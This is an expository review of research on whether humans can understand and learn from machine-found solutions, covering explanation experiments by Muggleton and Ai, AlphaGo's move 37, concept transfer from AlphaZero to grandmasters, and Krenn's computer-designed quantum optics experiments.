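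The reasoning is plausible. Nothing in the rules of chess guarantees that a perfect strategy can be compressed into a few ideas. A short description has to exploit regularities, and some of the four million entries may depend on accidents of where four pieces happen to stand. But Berliner and Day's failure does not establish this for queen against rook, since Browne later found enough regularity to win. It is also hard to see how a failed search for ideas could ever settle the matter, because the next player might succeed. (Mathematics offers firmer results about proofs of unbounded length, but an endgame is finite.)

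Michie's later *Discovery as Collaboration* describes how a chess master, a programmer and a learning program built a theory of an endgame for which all earlier attempts had failed. The master divided the problem into parts, then taught the program by examples within that framework. Michie claims that this method can give a program a deeper and more complete theory than an unaided human could reach. Because people chose the structure at the start, they had a better chance of following the result than if they had started from a finished table. This gives some reason for optimism about new systems, but less about solutions that already exist in an unreadable form.

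### Weak, strong and ultra-strong learning

*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) sets out three grades of machine learning that Michie proposed in 1988. A *weak* learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A *strong* learner also states what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An *ultra-strong* learner also teaches people what it has learned, and they then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

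The last grade lets one measure whether a system is understandable without asking users if they found an explanation clear. Thirty years after Michie proposed it, Muggleton and colleagues knew of no earlier documented attempt to test it.

They tested it on 43 cognitive science students in Osnabrück who knew logic and the programming language Prolog. The students had to work out when two substances in an invented chemistry counted as "exothermic". The chemistry was a disguised family tree, and "exothermic" stood for the grandparent relation. A pair qualified if the first substance was linked to an intermediate one, and that one to the second, by either of two relations. Metagol, a program that finds logical rules to fit a set of examples, had derived four rules that defined the concept.

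Twenty-two students first looked for the rules themselves. Thirteen wrote down an answer, and the researchers excluded the one student who got it right from the scores. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, then 5.24 on a similar test after reading Metagol's rules. A separate group of 21, who saw the rules without first trying to find them, averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24. Practice on the first test therefore can't explain most of the improvement. The whole session took about 20 minutes.

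So these students could use a concept that they had failed to discover, and they needed only minutes to learn it. But the concept was not a new solution. The students already knew what a grandparent was, and the experiment had only hidden the idea behind strange names. The questions also tested whether students could apply the rules, which is part of comprehension. But Berliner and Day wanted to know why the rook's defence works, and a definition leaves little of that kind to explain.

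In an earlier experiment in the same paper, Muggleton and colleagues also measured time. They gave 78 students short logic programs that defined family relations and asked seven questions about each. Students who took longer tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.38), probably because people spend longer on what they find difficult, not because taking longer makes them understand less. Time spent on an explanation is therefore a poor measure of how well someone has understood it.

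Length was also an unreliable guide to difficulty. Students scored lowest on the definition of "ancestor", which is short but refers to itself (an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor). Those who named the relation correctly averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. Perhaps the name helped, because a student who recognised an ancestor could answer from what she already knew about families instead of working through the rules. Muggleton and colleagues allow that the reverse may be true, and that students who were better at answering the questions were also better at finding the name.

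### When an explanation does harm

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) asked whether a correct explanation could also make people less accurate. They define an explanation's effect as the average accuracy of people who studied it minus that of people who studied only the examples. They call the explanation beneficial if the difference is positive and harmful if it is negative.

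Their first three trials used noughts and crosses and found no consistent effect. The adults already played too well to improve much, and the schoolchildren took in too little. So the researchers disguised the game as *Island Game*, in which players take turns to occupy nine territories on three islands. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Every winning line in noughts and crosses corresponds to an island or a resource, but few people would notice.

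The researchers recruited 90 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. The main analysis covered 58 people whose first scores were close to the average, in two groups of 29. Each person answered 15 questions about the best move, trained on nine positions and then answered 15 more questions, which were rotated or reflected versions of the first set. The questions were split equally among positions that could be won in one, two or three moves. During training, both groups found out which move was right, and one group also received explanations in words and pictures, adapted from rules learned by a program called MIPlain.

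The rules rely on *pairs*. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, a player should make two pairs, since the opponent can block only one, and leave the opponent with no pairs.

| Position | MIPlain's rule | Result with the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete a line | No significant benefit |
| Win in two moves | Make two pairs and leave the opponent none | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
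| Win in three moves | Make exactly one pair, so that after the opponent's reply you have no pair but can win in two | Worse after training, from an equal start (p = 0.005) |

(The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanation had no effect.)

Anyone who followed the third rule would win, yet people who received it did worse than people who had only seen examples. Ai and colleagues think the people given the rule learned and applied only part of it. That seems likely, because a player who remembers "make one pair" but forgets what the position must look like after the opponent's reply has a reason to prefer a bad move, unlike someone who never saw the explanation. A half-understood explanation can also lead people to ignore common sense. One participant could have won immediately on one island but instead made a move that fitted a strategy of keeping the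 opponent off another.

### The cognitive window

To explain these results, Ai and colleagues turn Michie's idea into a *cognitive window* with two limits, one on learning a rule and one on applying it.

The first limit concerns the number of possible theories that a learner would have to search through. They estimate it as

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

where m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts that can fill them, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules that everybody in the group can comprehend. An explanation from a larger space of theories should do harm.

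The Island Game had four templates, two basic concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and at most two conditions, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 possibilities for each rule. The Mechanical Turk participants could describe about two rules, so their limit was 32² = 1,024 possibilities. A small group of students in Bamberg could describe about four, which gives 32⁴, or roughly a million. MIPlain's full strategy for winning in three moves has seven rules, which gives 32⁷, or about 34 billion, far above both limits.

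The second limit is the effort of using the explanation. Ai and colleagues count the symbols a person would have to handle at each step. A board counts as 10 symbols, one for the board itself and one for each of its nine squares. Asking for a legal move takes 12 symbols, stating the move with the old and new boards takes 21, and confirming the answer takes 1, for a total of 34. An explanation should bring no benefit if applying its rule takes at least as many symbols as solving the problem from the most basic concepts. This fits the first row of the table, since being told to complete a line saves no work. For wins in two moves, counting pairs replaces part of the search, and the rule is also short enough to learn.

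The account is sensible, but it is weaker than a confirmed prediction because Ai and colleagues estimated the limits of two and four rules from the same experiment they used them to explain. Positions won in three moves are also generally harder than those won in two, so the length of the explanation was not the only difference. The comparison in Bamberg included only two students without explanations and seven with them, and showed no reliable effect.

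Ai and colleagues also asked some participants to explain moves they had made. For wins in two moves, only 2 of 37 descriptions from the Mechanical Turk group with explanations were of high quality, compared with 1 of 33 from the group without them. The scores of the group with explanations had still improved, so people could apparently use more of the rule than they could put into words, which would count as partial comprehension at best. For wins in three moves, none of the 86 descriptions from either sample were of high quality.

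### From small games to real discoveries

The harmful result matters for the NIST claim because it suggests that studying an explanation without enough time to finish can do harm as well as waste time. In the Island Game, someone who did this could end up less able than if she had never seen the explanation. If that holds elsewhere, a person who must act soon may do better to rely on a verified answer than to start an explanation she cannot finish.

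I would not put much weight on the particular limits, however, because each session lasted only about an hour and nobody tested whether a week of practice would have turned the harm into a benefit. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching long strategies in small pieces and gradually introducing harder tasks and explanations. This could work, since the notion of a pair already combines several observations, and a player who has learned to treat "two pairs" as a single idea has fewer rules left to learn.

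Experts may have a wider window for the same reason. A grandmaster has thousands of hours of practice and many concepts that a paid online participant lacks, so two or four rules may not be a general human limit. The trials also used rules that a program had expressed in symbols from the start, so they provide little evidence about systems whose strategies are not in that form. With a neural network, researchers would first have to extract concepts before teaching them.

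## AlphaGo's move 37 and the chess ideas AlphaZero taught to grandmasters

AlphaGo is a program for the board game Go, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world championships, by four games to one. It chose its moves using a search that relied on neural networks, which turn a board position into long lists of numbers. To learn from it, people had to study its moves or find a way to extract ideas from the networks.

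### Move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. Early in the game they mostly play on the third line from the edge, which secures territory along the side, and the fourth, which gives more influence over the centre.

AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Its 19th stone, the 37th move of the game, went on the fifth line, diagonally above a white stone on the fourth. Players call this a shoulder hit, and it is a normal move on the fourth line, against a stone on the third. The usual objection to playing it on the fifth line was that White could extend along the fourth and gain more territory there than Black's influence over the centre was worth.

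Brinkmann and colleagues (2022) report in *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* that AlphaGo estimated the chance of a human playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. According to a participant in an online discussion, *what was so great about move 37*, the commentators first suspected a slip of the mouse, then said that they did not understand the move, then that it was known to be bad, and finally began to change their minds.

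Lee took between 12 and 15 minutes to reply, depending on the account. Each player had two hours before overtime, and both used all of it, according to Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016). Lee therefore spent at least a tenth of his two hours on one move.

It is hard to say when the purpose of the move became clear. Fan Hui, a three-time European champion who had lost five games to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, was also puzzled at first. He said that after about ten seconds he saw how the new stone worked with the 18 black stones already on the board. Other professionals needed longer. American Go E-Journal reported that the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead in the middle of the game, when AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was already high by DeepMind's account. The most thorough human study of the match came out six months later. Understanding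 move 37 might therefore take ten seconds or half a year, depending on the reader and on how much she has to understand. The ten-second figure is only Fan's own report, and nobody tested whether he could use the idea in a similar position.

Move 37 was also hard to verify. Lee resigned after 211 moves, but AlphaGo's win doesn't prove that move 37 was good, because 174 moves followed it and a stronger player can win despite a poor move. Go has no table of perfect play like the one for the chess endgame of king and queen against king and rook, so the best check is another strong program. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) analysed the game with KataGo, a later program that anyone can download. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit. Like AlphaGo, KataGo learned by playing against itself, so the two programs could share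 a mistake, but human judgement of the move is unlikely to be more reliable.

### The explanation AlphaGo could provide

Google's *AlphaGo* (2016) describes the three components AlphaGo used to choose its moves. The *policy network* suggested promising moves. Its developers first trained it on 30 million moves from games by human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time. The *value network* estimated who was winning. The search used both networks to simulate many continuations, and AlphaGo picked the move that did best in them.

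A person can look at the output of each component: a probability for each move, an estimated chance of winning, and likely lines of play from the search. In an invented example, a display gives the shoulder hit a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human and a 52% chance of winning, while the figures for a more ordinary move are 30% and 50%. Below each move, the display shows ten moves of how play might continue.

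These numbers have good explanation accuracy because the program used them. Chef Watson's scores and the distances in an endgame table are accurate in the same way, though the distances are proven and 52% is an estimate. The lines of play are closer to a reason, since a professional can follow them and see what Black gets if White replies as expected. If White replies differently, she needs another line. The display doesn't show what the stone is for, which other stones it depends on, or when the same shoulder hit would be a mistake.

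In 2016 people supplied those reasons. Fan Hui worked with two top professionals, Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang, on commentaries to all five games against Lee and to three games that AlphaGo had played against itself. American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* (2016) reports that the commentaries also drew on the program's assessments during play. In one commentary, from *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, Fan assures readers that White's 20th move is not a misprint. An earlier exchange of moves in that game puzzled him, so he asked Gu and Zhou, who told him that it was unusual but lost nothing.

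Their answer is useful to players, but it is a human judgement about the position. As with the chain of shared flavours that Varshney, Rajani and Socher proposed for recipes, it could help people understand the move without matching anything in AlphaGo's calculation. This may not matter much to someone who only wants to play better Go.

A player can also look for the reasons behind a move by experimenting on the program. She can move one white stone slightly, run the program again and see whether it still rates the shoulder hit highly. Each run gives her only another number, but after enough of them she may notice what the move depends on. Most players could not do this in 2016, because DeepMind had not released AlphaGo.

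### How professional play changed

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to have learned most from programs. For every move, they had KataGo choose its own move in the same position, and they compared the two. Their Decision Quality Index is

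DQI = 100% − (win rate of KataGo's move − win rate of the player's move).

If KataGo's move wins 54% of the time and the player's move wins 51%, the index is 97. A player who picks KataGo's move scores 100.

Each game's novelty score was 60 minus the number of the first move that produced a sequence not already in the database. A game that departed from known sequences at move 10, for example, scored 50. This score tends to fall over the years even if players stay equally inventive, because the database keeps growing.

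Between 1950 and 2016 the quality of moves hardly changed, which surprised the researchers, who had expected steady progress. After 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee and other superhuman programs appeared, it rose clearly. Novelty had been drifting down, and it jumped at the same time. Shin and colleagues then fitted a regression that allowed for differences between players and between stages of the game. Its coefficients give the following averages, in percentage points, relative to ordinary moves in the earlier period:

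| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

New moves improved by about 1.1 points and the rest by 0.6. Before 2016, professionals' new moves were clearly worse on average than their other moves, though by a small margin, and afterwards they were almost as good. The regression cannot establish whether novelty caused the improvement or both came from studying with programs, and Shin and colleagues leave this question open.

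In their data, the quality of the first ten moves seems to have risen slightly in the 1980s and then dropped again. The researchers speculate that players had found better openings, failed to appreciate their value and gave them up. If so, a program could have verified those openings decades earlier, even without explaining why they were good.

The timing suggests that seeing a superhuman program's moves was not enough for players to improve. *Computers and chess masters* reports findings by Choi and colleagues that quality stayed roughly level until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning came out. By then AlphaGo's games against Lee had been public for almost a year, and the commentaries by Fan, Gu and Zhou for a few months. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off at a gain of about two points in less than two years. Younger players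 gained considerably more than older ones.

The same article describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues. Go players serving in the Korean Army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The army group was presumably small, so the lack of a significant improvement is weak evidence that they did not improve at all. Still, the result fits the timing, and both suggest that professionals got better when they could use a program to analyze their own positions.

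These are the best figures in this literature for how long experts take to absorb new solutions. Lee said after the match that AlphaGo's style was so unusual that he needed time to adjust. The profession as a whole took roughly two years to adjust, working daily with programs that gave numbers and lines of play in response to every question. Even then, the adjustment was far from complete. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human player has exceeded an Elo rating of 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Differences in Elo rating translate into expected results, and by the standard formula a human rated 3,900 would win about one game in 1,600 against AlphaGo Zero.

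### Did players learn reasons or copy moves?

Players could have got these results by memorising what the programs do. Brinkmann and colleagues cite a study that compared human moves from the last 300 years with those of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves had gradually come to agree more with the program's, and agreement rose steeply after 2017, when players could use such a program. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that people may be copying solutions from AI and passing them on.

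Shin and colleagues ran several tests to see whether memorisation could explain everything.

- They threw out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice. The quality of the remaining moves still rose after 2016.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so no player could have memorised the best move there. Quality rose for moves 21 to 50 as well.
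- They looked at the first reply after an opponent departed from KataGo's preferred line, since a memorised sequence is no help at that point. These replies improved too.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that the program played against itself to the database, dated just before the change. Moves that players had merely taken over from such games would then no longer count as new. The jump in novelty hardly changed.

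These results make it very unlikely that professionals were only reciting sequences, but they are weaker evidence that players understood the reasons for their moves. Much of a Go opening consists of local patterns in the corners, so a player who notices that programs often play a certain corner invasion can copy it in games that are new as a whole, without knowing why it works. The tests would miss this kind of copying, because her move would often be good, might differ from KataGo's first choice, and could come after move 20 or after a surprise from her opponent.

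Copying a pattern successfully takes some judgement about where it fits, so it is more than imitation. The players could apply something from the programs to new problems, which is part of comprehension, but nobody tested whether they could explain why it worked. The millions of recorded moves don't include explanations from the people who made them.

### Finding a concept inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players do not have, and to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025). The study is a more direct test than anything in Go of whether experts can learn from a novel solution, because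 the researchers chose what to teach and then tested the grandmasters on it.

Each layer of AlphaZero's network turns a chess position into a list of numbers called activations. Layer 19, one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues searched for concepts, produces 16,384 of them. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge and represent it as a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present in a position. Geometrically, the concept is a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far the position lies along it.

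To find the weights, they use AlphaZero's search:

1. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it considers worse.
2. A concept that motivates the preferred line should be more strongly present in that line than in the worse one. The researchers require this at every step of the line. (For a plan whose point is to avoid something, they reverse the requirement.)
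3. Among all the lists of weights that meet the requirements, a computer finds the one whose weights have the smallest total size, ignoring plus and minus signs. This makes most of the weights zero and so keeps the concept simple.

In symbols, they minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t, where v is the list of weights, z⁺ₜ is the activations in the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ is the activations in the worse line.

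For example, a layer with only three activations might have the values (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 1, 3) in the worse one. The preferred line's score must be at least 1 higher, since without a margin a list of zeros would pass. The first activation is the same in both lines, so it cannot help. A weight of ¼ on the second gives scores of 1.25 and 0.25, which just meets the requirement. Using the third activation instead would take a weight of −½, which is larger in absolute value, so the method returns (0, ¼, 0). Real concepts must satisfy many such requirements at once, because the researchers compare the preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different points.

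The method assumes that a network stores each concept as a single direction. Earlier research on many kinds of network gives this some support, but the search would miss any concept that AlphaZero stores in a more complicated way.

### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Most directions found this way are useless for teaching. Some represent things every chess player knows, and others fit only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore started from positions likely to be difficult. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger (enough to score about 61% against the other), and kept the positions where the two disagreed about the best move.

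They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero, taken from partway through its training, could learn each concept. This pupil agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the positions that exemplified the concept. They trained it to match the finished AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they also trained it on positions picked at random from AlphaZero's games, and it learned much less from those. After 50 passes through a small set of positions that shared a concept, the pupil reached a level that had taken AlphaZero another 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

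To test for novelty, they measured how well each concept could be rebuilt from directions that occur in grandmasters' games and from directions in AlphaZero's own games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always did better, regardless of how many directions were used. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

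They also offer more general evidence that AlphaZero has ideas that people lack. In layer 19 of AlphaZero's network, 17,184 positions from its own games span 8,269 independent directions, while the same number of positions from grandmasters' games span 7,857. But the network learned from AlphaZero's games, so it may simply represent finer distinctions among the kinds of position it was trained on.

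The novelty filter is also limited because it compares a concept with what grandmasters play, as represented by AlphaZero's network, and grandmasters may know ideas they rarely play. The best evidence on novelty comes from the grandmasters, who described some of the moves as "something new" and "not natural".

### Testing four grandmasters

In the final experiment, the researchers taught four grandmasters, all current or former world champions of some kind, and kept their names private. Each grandmaster got their own three or four concepts, 13 in all. For each concept, they got four puzzles before the teaching and usually four more afterwards.

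In the first phase the grandmasters looked for the best move in each puzzle. In the second they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's move and the lines from its search. In the third they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers did not tell them which puzzles belonged together or what the concepts were. They gave no explanations in words because these can introduce errors, and because chess players are used to learning from puzzles grouped by theme. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

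| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). (Schut and colleagues give the fourth grandmaster's gain as 6 percentage points, which would be right for a score of 7 out of 16, but a score of 7 out of 15 makes it 9.) Performance rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

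In one of the puzzles, White has a bishop to develop, and the grandmaster put it on e3, a natural central square. AlphaZero first played it to g5, where it attacks nothing important, and moved it to e3 only after Black chased it away with a pawn move to h6. That pawn move matters a few moves later, when White can give up the queen, worth nine points by the usual count, for a knight and a bishop, worth six together. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn on h6 leaves Black's king exposed. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its original square.

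That is a proper reason, and a decent club player could probably follow it in a few minutes once somebody had pointed it out, but it explains only one puzzle. It is much harder to say what this puzzle has in common with the others for the same concept. In a second one, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to sacrifice a pawn in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept involves using tactical threats against the opponent's weaknesses to reach long-term and defensive goals. That description would fit a lot of good chess, and they admit it may miss much of the idea. They also looked for links between the concept and ideas that people have already named, and found links to control of space and to recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied the concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four, without being given a name or a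 definition for it.

So an expert may learn part of a concept from examples even if the people who extracted it cannot put it into words. With this method, AlphaZero comes close to Michie's ultra-strong learning, but the experiment does not compare the grandmasters with players who studied only the data.

The study's main weakness is that it had no control group of grandmasters who studied an equal number of AlphaZero's moves that had no concept in common. It did use this control for the program that served as a pupil. After seeing a dozen quiet, surprising solutions, any strong player might start to look for such moves, whatever the concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think that players at this level search for unusual moves anyway and would be less affected. Their argument is reasonable, but a player who found none of 12 solutions before the teaching could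 still have started to look for such moves more often.

The numbers are also small. The gain averaged 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error (a measure of the uncertainty in an average) of 0.12, which would make the result very secure. But 13 whole-number changes with that average, made up of eight rises, two falls and three zeros, cannot have a standard error much below 0.3, so the result looks far less certain. If teaching did nothing and each of the ten nonzero changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, a split at least as lopsided as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. The grandmaster with the lowest first score also gained the most and the one with the highest gained the least, which is partly what one would expect if luck played a large role in both tests.

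Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept and say that firm conclusions would need a larger one. A larger study would be difficult to run because there are few players of this strength and each puzzle takes them a long time. The study also did not measure how long the grandmasters took to understand the concepts. They had a fixed amount of time, and the researchers think that unlimited time might have produced deeper insights. The researchers also suggest letting players try their own moves against AlphaZero. Go professionals improved once they had programs they could question, which is a good reason to try this first.

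### Programs that play for a weaker partner

Researchers can also build a program that prefers ideas its partner can follow, instead of teaching people to follow a stronger player's ideas. Hamade and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* with two team versions of chess. In one, each move is randomly assigned to the strong or the weak member of the team. In the other, the strong member names a type of piece and the weak member decides where to move it. A brilliant plan can easily backfire in these games, because the weak partner may have to carry out the next step.

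The weak partners were also programs, some trained to imitate human amateurs. Strong programs modelled on AlphaZero did poorly in these teams because they chose moves as if they would also make all the later ones. Hamade and colleagues built programs that accounted for the partner's likely mistakes. These won more often in the team games, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

The partners did not need to understand anything, because the strong program only had to steer towards positions where a weak player's natural moves were good. This may be better for someone who has to act before she can learn, but it gives up some novel solutions. A program that chose moves for an amateur to continue would often have good reason to avoid the fifth-line shoulder hit, because the amateur would not know what to do with the stone.

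## Physics experiments designed by machine

Physicists can check an unfamiliar experimental design more directly than Go players can check an unfamiliar move. They know the equations for lasers, mirrors and crystals, so a computer can calculate what a set-up will do. The physicist Mario Krenn and his collaborators have used such calculations in programs that search for new designs, first for experiments with a few photons (particles of light) and later for detectors several kilometres long.

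### How MELVIN searched

In late 2013, Krenn, Anton Zeilinger and their colleagues in Vienna wanted to entangle three photons. Entangled particles share a single quantum state, so measuring one immediately fixes the results of measuring the others. In a *GHZ state*, which Zeilinger had described with Daniel Greenberger and Michael Horne in 1989, a measurement finds either every photon in state 0 or every photon in state 1. The team wanted a three-dimensional version, in which a measurement could also find every photon in state 2. They spent weeks designing set-ups on blackboards, but none worked, according to Scientific American's *AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*.

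Krenn then wrote a program called MELVIN. As Krenn, Malik and colleagues (2015) explain in *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments*, it repeats four steps:

1. It places components such as beam splitters, mirrors and holograms at random in up to six light paths.
2. It calculates the resulting quantum state with symbolic algebra.
3. It compares the state with criteria that the user has set, and starts again if they are not met.
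4. If they are met, it simplifies the set-up and reports it. It can also store the set-up as a new component for later searches.

In one search, MELVIN looked for an operation that turns state 1 into 2, 2 into 3 and 3 back into 1. It found nothing in 250 hours without stored set-ups, but needed 90 minutes on average with them.

There were about 10¹⁵ possible arrangements for entangled states. MELVIN ran for about 150 hours on a laptop and found 51 experiments, including the first practical design for a three-dimensional GHZ state, which the team had looked for and failed to find. The program supplied a list of components and the algebra, which showed what each set-up did but not why anyone would build it that way.

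Some of MELVIN's odd choices can be explained briefly. In 50 of the 51 experiments, one path from the crystals never mixed with the others. The experiments use two crystals that each emit a pair of photons, but sometimes both pairs come from the same crystal. Leaving one path unmixed keeps these unwanted events from setting off all four detectors. MELVIN also used beam splitters to throw away half the light, because it had no grey filters in its toolbox.

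### The solution that looked like a bug

One result took Krenn much longer to understand. In early 2016 he was reading printouts in a Vienna café when he found a solution he thought could only come from a bug. Each of the two crystals produced photons entangled in three dimensions, so he expected a combined entanglement of at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (2020) reports ten.

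Krenn eventually recognised a method from the early 1990s. Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel had overlapped one path from a crystal with one path from another, so that nobody could tell which crystal a photon had come from. Zeilinger and others later overlapped both paths. If each crystal alone produces 1,000 pairs a second, the two together can then produce 4,000 or none, depending on a small change in the length of a path. Physicists calculate the combined rate by adding the crystals' quantum amplitudes, which are proportional to the square roots of their rates, and squaring the total. When the crystals are in step, this gives (√1000 + √1000)² = 4,000, and when they are exactly out of step, it gives zero.

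MELVIN had placed its two crystals inside an interferometer, a device that splits a light path and joins it again. This made them equivalent to a larger number of crystals with overlapping paths. Krenn told Scientific American that once the team understood this, they could generalise the solution immediately. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues (2016) published the general method in *Entanglement by Path Identity* and said they had found it by analysing a program's output. The usual way to entangle four photons was to create pairs that were already entangled and then erase the evidence of which crystal each had come from. With path identity, the pairs don't need to be entangled beforehand, and there is never any such evidence to erase.

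Scientific American says that MELVIN's solutions took days or even weeks to understand, while Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues (2020), in *Conceptual understanding through efficient inverse-design of quantum optical experiments*, say weeks or even months. No one seems to have recorded how long this solution took to understand. The paper on path identity appeared in October 2016, so Krenn and his colleagues took less than a year to get from the café to a published method, including the time to extend the idea and write it up. They were specialists, and one of them had helped invent the older technique.

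Others have since used the idea. By 2021 a team led by Lan-Tian Feng had built a four-crystal version on a chip and collected data from it for more than 16 hours. *Colloquium* (2026), a review of ways to process quantum information with identical particles, explains path identity alongside other ways to entangle particles.

### Four crystals as a graph

While simplifying MELVIN's solutions, the team noticed they could draw an experiment as a *graph*, a set of dots joined by lines. Each dot stands for a photon's path to a detector, and each line stands for a crystal that can send one photon down each of the two paths it joins.

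The first example in the path identity paper has four paths, a, b, c and d, and four crystals. Crystals 1 and 2 emit pairs of horizontally polarised photons (H), crystal 1 into paths a and c and crystal 2 into b and d. Crystals 3 and 4 emit pairs of vertically polarised photons (V), crystal 3 into c and d and crystal 4 into a and b. The experimenters keep only events in which the crystals emit two pairs and all four detectors click.

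| Crystals that fire | Photons in a, b, c, d | All four detectors click? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes, all H |
| 3 and 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Yes, all V |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 2, 1 | No |
| 1 and 4 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 2 and 3 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | No |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 0, 1 | No |

If one crystal emits two photon pairs, two paths stay empty. That leaves only two possibilities, which are indistinguishable, so the photons are in the state (HHHH + VVVV)/√2, a GHZ state.

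A *perfect matching* is a set of lines that touches every dot exactly once. To find out what an experiment produces, one lists the perfect matchings of its graph. A reader can do this for four crystals in a few minutes without knowing much quantum mechanics. She can also work out what happens if the experiment changes. If crystal 1 breaks, only VVVV remains and the entanglement is gone. Adding a crystal between a and d changes nothing, because completing the matching would need another crystal between b and c.

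### Removing every unneeded crystal

A search can easily leave useless crystals like that one in a design, and they make it harder to read. Theseus, which Krenn, Kottmann and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes them. It starts with every possible line and gives each a weight, which stands for how strongly that crystal contributes. It then adjusts the weights to minimise

L = (1 − F) + α · Σ|ω|

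where F is the fidelity (how close the result is to the desired state, with 1 as a perfect match), Σ|ω| is the total size of the weights, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much that size counts. If the fidelity stays above 0.95 and the weights are small enough, Theseus deletes a line and repeats the process on the smaller graph.

For a three-dimensional GHZ state of six photons, it began with 135 lines. Four years earlier, Krenn and his co-authors had suggested that path identity could entangle six photons in five dimensions. If they meant perfect GHZ states, they were too optimistic, because a later argument about graphs showed that with more than four photons an unwanted term always appears. In the solution Theseus found, the unwanted term uses three crystals, one from each of the three wanted terms. Giving these three crystals a weight ω below 1 multiplies each wanted term by ω but the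 unwanted one by ω³. The fidelity is then

F = 3ω² / (3ω² + ω⁶) = 1 / (1 + ω⁴/3).

This is 75% at ω = 1 and 98% at ω = 0.5, though wanted events are then only a quarter as frequent. Someone who understands this can apply the same trick to other states without another search, as Krenn and colleagues did for larger numbers of photons.

They say that scientists can interpret such solutions almost in real time, but this is their own experience with a notation they invented, and they did not time other readers. A later case also suggests some caution. Krenn's student Sören Arlt used PyTheus, an open-source successor described in *Digital Discovery of 100 diverse Quantum Experiments with PyTheus* (2022), to look for ways to entangle particles that had never met. The resulting design looked nothing like the standard one, and Krenn was convinced it was wrong, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes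 Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*. A separate mathematical analysis confirmed the design, and in December 2024 a team in China reported that it had worked in the laboratory.

### One program for a whole family of designs

Even a graph with no spare lines describes only one experiment. A reader who wants the version with more photons has to guess the pattern or run the search again. Alternatively, a language model can write a short program that builds the design for any number of photons, and Krenn's group has trained one to do this. For the GHZ state above, such a program could look like this:

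```python
def ghz_crystals(n):          # n = number of photons, must be even
    crystals = []
    for path in range(n):
        neighbour = (path + 1) % n
        polarisation = "H" if path % 2 == 0 else "V"
        crystals.append((path, neighbour, polarisation))
    return crystals
```

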